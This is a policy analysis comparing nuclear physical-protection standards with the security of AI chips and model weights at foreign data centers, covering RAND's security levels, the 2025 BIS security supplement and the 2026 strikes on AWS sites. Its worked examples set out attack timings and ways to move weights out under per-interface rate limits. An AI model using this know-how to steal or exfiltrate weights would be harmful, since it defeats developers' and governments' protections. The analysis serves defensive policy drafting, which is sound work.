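Suppose thieves need 1 minute to cut a fence, 4 minutes to cross the yard and force a door, 10 minutes to open a vault, and 3 minutes to take the material and leave the site. The whole raid lasts 18 minutes. The guard in the alarm station needs 2 minutes to check the cameras and call for help, and the response force needs 10 minutes to arrive, so the response takes 12 minutes. Whether the force arrives before the thieves leave depends on which barrier triggers the first alarm.

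| First alarm | Delay remaining | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the thieves get through the fence | 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 minutes | 12 minutes | The force arrives with 5 minutes to spare |
| When they get through the door | 10 + 3 = 13 minutes | 12 minutes | The force arrives with 1 minute to spare |
| When they open the vault | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | The thieves left 9 minutes earlier |

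The barriers and the response force are the same in all three cases. Delay before the first alarm doesn't help the response force. The vault takes the thieves ten minutes to break into, but if the first alarm goes off when they open it, the response force has not spent those minutes driving to the site. A thicker fence would not help here either, because the fence alarm goes off only after the thieves are through.

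Engineers call the door the critical detection point because it is the last point at which an alarm still leaves the response force enough time to arrive. Even a perfect alarm on the vault would sound too late to help. Since real sensors sometimes fail, engineers calculate the chance that at least one sensor up to the critical detection point will detect an intruder. If the fence sensor detects 80 percent of intruders and the door sensor 50 percent, and they fail independently, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The response force therefore has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time. If it defeats an attacker of this strength 80 percent of the time, the system works 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

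If roadworks add two minutes to the drive, the response time rises to 14 minutes and the door alarm comes too late. Only the fence sensor then gives enough warning, so the chance of arriving in time falls to 80 percent and the system works 64 percent of the time. A regulator who checked the barriers and sensors but never timed the drive would miss this.

The calculation works best for outsiders who have to break in. An employee with a key can pass the fence, door and vault in a few minutes without setting off an alarm. The first real chance of detection may come when a colleague sees something odd or a radiation detector goes off at the exit, which is why the IAEA recommends constant surveillance and exit searches for Category I material. According to NTI, insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage for which details are known.

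*IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* (Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, 2013) credits Revision 5 with the first recommendations on insider threats and on giving priority to security culture, the habits and attitudes that make staff take protection seriously. NTI still considers Revision 5's treatment of insiders limited, and wants the next edition to recommend documented, regularly reviewed programs against insider threats, either for the whole country or for each facility.

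### Grading sabotage

The category table covers theft of material for a nuclear explosive. A saboteur does not need to remove any material, so the amount of weapons-usable material is a poor measure of the harm an attack could cause. The IAEA recommends grading sabotage by its radiological consequences, meaning the radiation that a successful attack could expose people and the environment to. Each state decides what level of release is unacceptable and what higher level requires the strongest protection.

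One site can rank very differently on the two scales. The fresh fuel at a power plant is in Category III for theft, but an attack on the plant's cooling systems might cause a large radioactive release. Equipment of that importance belongs in a "vital area", with its own barriers, alarms and access controls inside the protected area. A small store of fresh highly enriched uranium may be in Category I for theft but pose little radiological danger if someone blows it up. Where both scales apply, the IAEA recommends the stricter requirements. Its separate guidance on radioactive material covers the theft of material to scatter it elsewhere.

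Sabotage also makes the timing test harder to pass, because the response force must arrive before the damage happens and can no longer count on the time the attackers need to escape. Suppose the attackers in the earlier example want to blow up what is in the vault. An alarm at the fence now leaves 14 minutes, just enough for a 12-minute response. An alarm at the door leaves only 10 minutes, so a response force that could still catch thieves would arrive too late to stop saboteurs.

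An employee intent on sabotage can bypass the barriers entirely. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. NTI reports that Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules requiring two or three people to work together.

### Coarse categories and secret threats

Critics find the fixed categories too coarse. In the first example, a 200-gram purchase moved a stock from Category II to Category I, although the danger had hardly changed. The table also takes little account of chemical form. Two kilograms of plutonium in a metal ingot, which a thief could carry in a bag, are in the same category as two kilograms spread through tonnes of scrap that he would have to process first. The US Department of Energy uses a finer scale at its own sites that also considers how attractive each form of the material would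 be to a bomb maker. In the 1989 edition, the IAEA noted that a number of member states wanted a review of the table "as soon as possible", but the main thresholds are still the same.

The differences between national design basis threats seem more serious. Suppose two states each hold 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in identical buildings with the barriers and response time of the timing example. The first state assumes thieves with hand tools, and its building passes the test. The second assumes explosives, which cut the time to get through the door to 1 minute and the vault to 2. Even with an alarm at the fence, the remaining delay is only 6 minutes (1 + 2 + 3) and the response takes 12, so the building fails. A supplier that cannot see either threat description cannot easily tell which building is safer.

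Defenders of the system reply that a common minimum is easier to agree on and to check. Governments that would never share their intelligence about terrorists can accept a threshold of 2 kilograms, and an inspector can check it by weighing the material. NTI makes a similar case for the recommendations as a whole. It wants them to set a baseline specific enough that regulators, operators and visiting reviewers interpret it in the same way, while states can still choose methods that suit their laws, resources and threats. NTI would put technical detail in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster.

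The recommendations change slowly. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, counts five revisions since the IAEA first issued INFCIRC/225 in 1975. Revision 5 was still the current edition in February 2026, when NTI reported that work on its successor was under way. Member states have 120 days to comment on a draft, and a committee of their representatives must approve the final text. This makes the text widely acceptable but gives any government that dislikes a new threshold several chances to object.

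The defenders' reply is convincing for the category table, where a coarse line is acceptable because everybody can apply it. It is less convincing for the design basis threat, which each state sets privately. A supplier wanting more certainty could ask the host to agree to defend against a minimum level of attacker capability, perhaps specified in a confidential annex, and to plan for a stronger attacker if the host's own intelligence warranted it.

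## How to grade chips and model weights held abroad

The nuclear category table works because plutonium and uranium behave predictably. Two kilograms of plutonium, for example, are about as useful to a bomb maker in one country as in another. A host that guards chips and model weights needs a similar way to decide how much protection to provide. But chips and weights differ on the considerations behind the nuclear table, which are value to a thief, quantity and difficulty of removal. They also differ in whether anyone would notice the loss, a consideration borrowed from safeguards.

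### Chips

An ordinary thief can sell a stolen accelerator, and a buyer who cannot get a license can use it for computing. Chips have no equivalent of the minimum amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. A hundred chips do roughly a hundred times the work of one, and what their owner can do increases gradually with the number, so any threshold is a policy choice. One example is the 12 million TPP threshold in the BIS rule, equal to about 750 H100s, although BIS chose it to control remote use rather than theft.

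Chips are hard to carry off in bulk. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 750 chips weigh about 12 tonnes. Thieves would need trucks, a loading bay and several undisturbed hours. If they removed the chips from the servers, they would have far less to carry but would spend longer in the building. A technician could leave with one or two chips in a bag, which would be a serious loss for the owner but a small one for national security unless it happened often.

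An honest operator would notice missing chips, because a server that goes offline shows up on the operator's monitoring screens within minutes. An auditor can also check serial numbers against a list. Nuclear material is harder to account for because some of it sticks to pipes in a processing plant, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. But the monitoring data for chips goes to the operator, and an operator who is secretly selling them will not pass it on.

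Chips also age quickly. Data center owners usually write off servers in about five or six years, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Grades for chips should probably be based on computing performance instead of the number of chips, with a threshold that rises as the technology improves. Otherwise a host could end up guarding obsolete hardware at the strictest level.

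### Weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, explains why weights are the part of an AI system most worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. The thief also avoids the restrictions and monitoring the developer places on paying customers.

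A thief who has one complete copy of a model's weights gains little from extra copies, though each additional place where the developer keeps a copy gives thieves another chance to steal one. The grade therefore has to depend on what the model can do. This is much harder to establish than the mass of nuclear material, and RAND describes the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a nascent field.

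A thief can copy a one-terabyte model out of a data center in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. RAND treats the size of the largest models as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot or block than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Limits on how fast data can leave a site also depend on models being large. The nuclear timing test still applies in a way, because the defender has to detect the transfer and cut the connection before it finishes, but the response force at the gate plays no part.

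Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. It also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The American right to demand the return of nuclear exports would achieve little if applied to weights, since a host could return every drive and keep a copy.

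Encryption protects model weights somewhat as radiation protects irradiated fuel from theft. An encrypted copy is nearly useless to a thief if the key is in another country, so an encrypted backup could reasonably have a lower grade than a copy in use. But the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the lower grade would no longer apply at that point.

| | Fissile material | Chips | Weights |
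|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a thief | Main ingredient of a bomb | Resale price; computing power | Use of the model without training costs or restrictions |
| Amount that matters | A few kilograms | No natural threshold; hundreds or thousands | One complete copy |
| Removal | Someone must carry it out | Easy singly, slow in bulk | By portable drive or over a network, possibly in minutes |
| Would the loss be noticed? | Yes, within the limits of measurement | Yes, if the operator is honest | Perhaps never |
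| Recovery | Possible | Possible | Impossible to confirm |
| Loss of value with age | Negligible for most purposes | Within years | Varies; a dangerous capability may stay dangerous |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5 is the closest equivalent to nuclear material categories for model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also estimated which attackers could carry out each one. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it is meant to stop, and every higher level includes it too.

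| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Physical measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary security of a commercial cloud data center | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards; entry for authorized people only; a visitor log | Weights kept only on servers; encryption in transit; outside security reviews |
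| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Few routes to the weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | More guards; a record of all access; no personal devices near the hardware | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
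| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous inspection of devices | A completely isolated network; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

The largest step is from SL3 to SL4. Eight of the attack methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a well-run commercial site may have no defense against them. At SL4, RAND also recommends "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable and thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

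RAND's scale works more like a set of design basis threats with measures attached than like the nuclear category table it resembles. Each level describes how strong an attacker a site can resist. The scale does not specify which models need that resistance, and RAND states explicitly that the levels do not by themselves imply what outcome anyone should require. An AI agreement that required "SL4 for sensitive models" would still need an equivalent of the nuclear category table to determine which models are sensitive.

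The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. A negotiator should therefore treat the upper levels as informed judgment. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

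Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that protection will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A host's service might send an officer with a court order or place its own technician on the night shift. Nuclear agreements leave guarding to the host. If an agreement on weights did the same, a host that wanted the weights would be responsible for protecting them from its own agents.

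### Work since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, is the most detailed successor. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI developers and data center companies. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

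The draft would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each sit in one building and run only approved software. The enclaves would be part of a wider network with no outside connections. The buildings would follow parts of ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets, with double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out. Anyone entering the protected zone without an escort would need the highest of five grades of staff vetting, and nobody would work there alone.

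Two features of the draft would need to change before governments could use it in an agreement. The developer decides which of its models need SL5, and its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. This is like letting a nuclear operator choose the category of its own material and certify its own vault. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, and at a foreign site much of that help would have to come from the host government.

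Timing may matter even more, because the draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other requirements that take years to prepare. A supplier that approves a site for published models and expects to upgrade it later for closed ones may find that the upgrade requires a new building.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) looks beyond weights and proposes five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways these insights might leak and notes that some are short enough to convey in a brief conversation. A gate search cannot find them, so a promise of physical protection is poorly suited to this know-how. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top of the original scale and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If that is right, an attacker whom RAND placed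 at SL3 in 2024 may later belong at a higher level, so an agreement that names a level should also specify when the parties will review it.

Less is known about the level that developers meet. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3, but that judgment is now two years old. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker offered only a personal estimate because no public statement existed. This matters in a negotiation because a host faced with a demand for SL4 can fairly ask whether the American developer meets it at home.

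### Guarding chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating chips as a nuclear material, with the goal that we "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that governments have limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling the inputs that are hardest to obtain, and that for AI this input is computing power. It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its score on standard tests. Advanced chips are also hard to make, like enriched uranium, and they are physical objects, so a government can find out where they are.

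On the supply side, the comparison with nuclear material is strong and may even favor chips. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies. A handful of firms could therefore put the same condition into nearly every sale. Chips can also have built-in safeguards, which uranium cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose firmware that would let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if someone takes it to a forbidden country. They do not expect this to be perfect, but a stolen chip is of little use to a thief if it soon stops working.

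They mostly recommend tracking. Sellers would apply for licenses, buyers would report every resale or move, officials would visit sites, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. In the nuclear field, much of this falls under export licensing and safeguards, so the uranium comparison better supports a duty to account for chips than a duty to put them under armed guard.

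The comparison is weaker on remote use, since nobody can build a bomb from uranium that stays locked in somebody else's vault.

Weights cause a bigger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation between capability and the computing power used to create a model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A group that could never assemble the hardware to train a leading model might be able to run a stolen one on a few servers, and strict control of large chip stocks would not stop it. The paper does treat the security of weights as a separate task, so this objection applies more to the slogan than to the full strategy.

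The argument also depends on computing power remaining the main source of AI progress. Belfield, who favors a nuclear-style regime for chips, accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Controls on uranium face no comparable risk, because every nuclear bomb needs fissile material.

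### Sabotage and war

The scales described so far deal with theft. RAND notes that sabotage matters, but its 2024 levels don't cover it. The 2026 war with Iran showed how large that omission is for a site in the Gulf.

On March 1, 2026, drone strikes damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS confirmed that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

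AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and several large banks and the delivery company Careem reported disruptions. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, and Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after what it called an Iranian attack. The March strikes are better documented because AWS confirmed the direct hits.

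In mid-September, AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customer data in both countries was permanently lost.

Site guards could have done almost nothing to prevent the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at these sites are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles. Guards can evacuate staff, let the fire service in and keep strangers away from the wreckage afterward. Keeping strangers away deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a damaged building may have broken walls and alarms that no longer work, while the drives inside are still readable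 and could hold a closed model's weights.

The host's armed forces are responsible for defending against drones and missiles, much as they are for attacks beyond the design basis threat at a nuclear plant. The UAE seems to have reached the same conclusion. Six people told Reuters that it was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites. Iran threatened the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, in April. G42, the UAE company in charge, says work is proceeding as planned.

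Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost of the largest projects to hundreds of billions of dollars. Drones are slower, so interceptors have a better chance against them. Still, a host could not keep a promise to protect a site from every attack.

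The revised UAE plan would also replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. This would limit the damage from any one missile strike. But every site that runs a closed-weight model needs a copy of the weights, and RAND recommends that developers keep copies in as few places as possible. A drafter has to decide whether missile strikes or theft of the weights is the more important danger for the model in question.

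Sabotage of a nuclear facility may spread radiation far beyond the site, but destroying a data center mainly hurts its owner and the people who rely on its services. A data center's sabotage grade should therefore depend on who relies on it. The host country has the stronger reason to pay for protection against sabotage, because its banks may stop working if the data center is destroyed. The supplier has more to fear from theft, because nobody can use chips and weights that have been destroyed.

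### Grading two sites with 5,000 chips

Suppose two sites abroad each hold 5,000 H100s in 625 servers. Each site has about 80 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in the BIS rule. Site A runs only open-weight models. Site B runs a frontier developer's closed model that the supplier believes foreign intelligence services want. A table based on chip count would put both sites in the same category.

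Chip theft poses the same danger at both sites. A truckload of 40 servers would weigh over five tonnes and contain 320 chips, about 6 percent of the stock. That risk justifies a medium grade of protection, with guards, a reliable inventory and searches at the exit, but probably not a force able to fight off soldiers.

It should not be lower than that. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 5,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁸. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which either site could perform in just under four months. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the leading models, but anyone who stole the whole stock would have substantial computing power.

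The two sites differ in the weights they hold. Site A's weights need no protection against theft because anyone can download them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. At Site B, the attacker is a capable state, which suggests at least SL4. The site as a whole takes the stricter of its two grades, as a nuclear site would.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s |
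| Weights | Published | Closed, frontier model |
| Grade for theft of chips | Medium | Medium |
| Grade for theft of weights | None | High (SL4 or above) |
| Overall grade for theft | Medium | High |

If the agreement set protection by chip count at the level Site B needs, Site A's operator would have to pay for isolated storage and four layers of security to protect files that are free on the internet. If it used the level that suits Site A, Site B's weights would be protected only about as well as valuable freight.

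A much smaller installation shows the error more clearly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on 13 of them, and two ordinary servers with a total of 16 chips are more than enough. If the developer put a copy of Site B's model on two such servers in a regional office, that office would hold 0.3 percent as many chips as Site B but need the same protection for the weights. A threshold of 750 chips, or even 100, would not cover the office.

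Chip count remains the right measure of the danger from unapproved use, which is the same at both sites. A forbidden customer who rents all 5,000 chips gets the same computing power at either site, whatever models normally run there.

The grade a site gets for its weights can also change without a delivery of equipment. If a customer loads a closed model onto Site A's servers, Site A immediately needs the same protection as Site B, even though its chips haven't changed. If Site B's developer publishes its model, the reason for Site B's higher grade disappears. Nuclear material usually changes category when someone moves or processes it, which a regulator can anticipate. The host therefore has to require data center operators to report new closed weights before they arrive, because a later count of the equipment will not reveal them.

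## The security standard the United States wrote for foreign data centers in 2025

The closest American equivalent to INFCIRC/225 for AI is Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, which BIS issued with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Its 19 paragraphs set out what a data center operator had to do to get and keep Data Center VEU status. They cover guards, software, staff, shipments and the storage of model weights, but also include much trade policy.

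No operator ever had to comply with the main security paragraphs. Their deadline was January 15, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). But BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A drafter can learn from the wording but has no record of how the requirements would work in practice.

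### Two kinds of approved operator

Data Center VEU status required operators to prove their security up front, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. The January 2025 rule split the status in two.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. One approval let them build in any country except Macau and those under an American arms embargo (the "restricted countries" below). National status was open to companies from most of the rest of the world, but each approval covered one host country and a limited amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster put that limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.

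Both kinds of operator had to meet the same security requirements. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, BIS required each to hold the status. An owner that could not certify every point alone had to name the other companies involved in its operations and supply written commitments from them. This handles the complicated ownership of data centers fairly well, because it applies to the companies directly, without requiring the host country to pass a law.

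### The computer security baseline

Paragraph 14 starts from two American government standards. NIST 800-53 is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls for information systems. FedRAMP High is a selection of about 400 of those controls, which a cloud company must meet before it can hold the federal government's most sensitive unclassified data.

BIS added nine more controls from the same catalog, which it listed only by code. PE-3(3) requires guards at the entrances day and night, and CA-8(3) requires testers to try to get past those entrances. CA-8(3) is the closest the text comes to the mock attacks at nuclear plants, though a tester with a forged badge is a much milder test than six armed attackers. Other additions require practical exercises in staff training, security rules for outside contractors, and a team that watches the network for attacks.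 The rest limit access by job role, restrict what software people can install, and require the company to budget for security.

The operator also had to rate model weights "high" for secrecy, protection against alteration, and availability. This is the top rating under FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates information by the harm its loss would cause. The nuclear equivalent would be putting all material in Category I.

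The rule graded model weights at an earlier step, when it decided which ones to control. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Perkins Coie described as about twice the training of the most advanced models of the time. It exempted closed models trained with less computation than a model as good as the best open-weight one. This exemption is clever because it automatically releases closed models from control as open-weight models catch up. But training computation is a crude measure. It indicates how much effort went into a model, and two models with the same figure may differ greatly in what they could help a thief do.

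Every year an outside assessor had to attest that the site met the baseline. The assessor needed accreditation from FedRAMP and had to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Such firms mainly serve companies that supply the American government, so an operator in Jakarta or Riyadh would probably have had to bring one in from the United States. The United States would at least have known the assessor's qualifications, whereas a country that exports nuclear material often doesn't know those of the host's nuclear regulator.

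Paragraph 15 added rules specific to AI. The operator had to follow *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance sheet from the National Security Agency, and the related goals of CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The operator also had to keep logs of how customers used the system, including any further training of models.

### Guards, barriers and the 15-minute response

The physical requirements take up only a few lines. Every site had to follow three sections of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Server areas could have no windows. Each site also needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter intrusion detection system (sensors along the boundary) "with a 15-minute response time".

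Under the nuclear timing test, if 15 minutes covers the time from the alarm to the guards' arrival, an attacker must need more than 15 minutes to complete the attack, including the escape if the goal is theft. BIS set no minimum delay, so the operator would have had to work out how long the building would delay an attacker.

Suppose sensors at the fence detect two pairs of thieves with a van and trolleys. They need 1 minute to reach the building, 2 to force the outer door and 1 to get through the door of the server hall, so they reach the racks 4 minutes after the alarm. Each pair takes 4 minutes to unbolt and load a server, and driving away takes 2 minutes. Saboteurs follow the same route but do not need to escape.

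| Attackers' aim | Reach the racks | Work inside | Leave | Total after the alarm | Extra delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal 40 servers | 4 min | 80 min | 2 min | 86 min | None |
| Steal 4 servers | 4 min | 8 min | 2 min | 14 min | More than 1 min |
| Steal drives that hold model weights | 4 min | 1 min | 2 min | 7 min | More than 8 min |
| Destroy a few racks | 4 min | 1 min | None | 5 min | More than 10 min |

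A 15-minute response is fast enough to stop thieves who want a truckload of chips, because moving the heavy servers accounts for most of the delay. It is much too slow to stop someone who wants a few drives or means to do damage. An inner door that takes 6 minutes to open instead of 1, plus steel cages around the racks that take another 4, would add 9 minutes. Stealing the drives would then take 16 minutes, long enough for responders to arrive, but sabotage would take only 14. FedRAMP High requires operators to encrypt stored data, so stolen drives might be useless without the keys, but encryption doesn't protect the racks from damage.

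The wording also leaves parts of this calculation unclear. If the 15 minutes run only from a guard's call for help, and the guard first spends 2 minutes checking the cameras, the building must delay intruders for more than 17 minutes. The improved building would then fail against the drive thieves too. An operator who chose patrols would not have needed sensors at the fence. The building alarms that FedRAMP High requires might sound only after the thieves had forced the outer door, leaving the defender 3 fewer minutes.

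BIS also did not say who must respond. A single unarmed guard who arrived on time would satisfy the requirement as written, although he could do little against the attackers described in a nuclear design basis threat. Anyone who borrows this provision should at least state when the response time begins and what the responders must be able to do.

Two other duties in paragraph 14 are harder to interpret. The operator had to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", and hardware and software mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering. Tamper-evident casings and checks on a chip's software are familiar tools for the second duty. Preventing seizure is harder if the host government is taking the chips, since no company can lawfully resist the local police by force. The operator could arrange to lock the chips remotely or destroy the encryption keys, and BIS may have had something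 like this in mind, but the paragraph does not specify the measures or who is likely to seize the chips.

### Where controlled weights could go

Outside the trusted group of 19 countries (the United States and its 18 partners), an operator could store controlled weights only at a site that a company from the group owned or operated. The site also had to meet the requirements for baseline security, AI-specific security and staff. Operators could not store the weights in restricted countries at all. Because the company could either own or operate the site, an Emirati property company could own the building if an American cloud company ran it.

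Paragraph 7 also barred approved operators from training controlled models outside the trusted group without BIS's permission, except for limited further training of an existing model. Most foreign sites would therefore have received finished weights and run them for customers, which makes the connection to those customers the obvious route for stealing the weights.

### The six-month rule

BIS required operators to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organization used. Operators also had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly. They had to determine the data rate each interface needed for its legitimate purpose, limit it to that rate, and monitor it. If that rate was high enough to copy the weights out in six months or less, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, which is a fixed set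 of requests that a program can make, such as "answer this prompt".

Six months is about 15.7 million seconds. For a model that takes up one terabyte, the line therefore falls at:

*1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,700,000 seconds ≈ 64,000 bytes per second*

This is 64 kilobytes a second, very little for a data center. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries nearly 20,000 times as much.

Text, however, needs very little capacity. A model that writes 50 tokens a second (a token is a piece of a word, about four characters long) sends each user roughly 200 bytes a second, so an interface could serve about 320 people at once before it reached 64 kilobytes a second. Popular commercial services have many more users than that, and nearly all of them would fall under the stricter rule. They could keep serving all their customers, who already reach the model through an API of the kind BIS describes,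 but the operators would have to review that API closely for ways to extract the model.

Engineers would notice the rule far more. Many of them manage servers through a remote login that, unlike a narrow API, can copy any file. The operator would have to replace such a login with a short list of permitted commands or limit it to less than 64 kilobytes a second. At that speed, a one-gigabyte diagnostic file takes more than four hours to download. This delay is a real drawback when a system has failed and customers are waiting, but the rule restricts the kind of access a thief with a stolen password would want.

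The threshold scales with the size of the model. For a 100-gigabyte model it falls to 6.4 kilobytes a second, or about 32 simultaneous users, which is sensible because a smaller file is easier to steal. But a thief can shrink the file before sending it. Storing the terabyte model at half a byte per weight instead of one halves its size, usually with some loss of quality, and the thief can then send it out in three months at 64 kilobytes a second.

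A more serious weakness is that the rule applies to each interface separately. Ten interfaces, each limited to 60 kilobytes a second, would all fall below the threshold but could together send out the whole terabyte in 19 days. A better version would cap the total for the site and specify whether the limit must be built into hardware. RAND recommends hardware limits from SL4 upward, since an intruder who controls the software that sets a limit can raise it.

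### Shipments and staff

Chips are easier to steal from a truck than from a guarded data center. Paragraph 16 required the operator to agree on a shipment security plan with the chip provider, use vetted carriers, record who held the goods at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. The operator had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. By comparison, American nuclear licensees must report a loss of plutonium or enriched uranium within an hour of discovering it. Chip theft is less urgent, but a smuggler could move stolen chips through several countries in a month. A deadline of a day or two would add very little burden for an honest operator.

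The staff rules in paragraph 18 deal mostly with foreign ties. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access against American sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a restricted country. Former employees of companies headquartered in those countries needed further checks. The operator also had to run an insider-threat program, based on CISA's guide, to spot employees who might steal or help others steal.

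These exclusions were both too wide and too narrow. The restricted countries include Iraq, Lebanon and Sudan, which supply many workers to the Gulf. Read literally, the rule would not have let a former state-school teacher from Beirut walk through the server hall alone. It did not exclude a former officer of the host's own intelligence service, although RAND's warning about sites abroad concerns such services. The Supplement also did not require the host to help with background checks.

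### What host governments had to promise

Paragraph 12 did place a requirement on some host governments. An operator from outside the trusted group, which covered most of the world's operators, could qualify for national status only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its own government and the United States. The main regulation is less strict. It says that such assurances from the host country "may be sought" before BIS grants national status, which left room to question whether they were compulsory.

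According to Perkins Coie, the rule also set a quota equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips for each country outside the trusted group, which a government could double by giving certain assurances to the United States.

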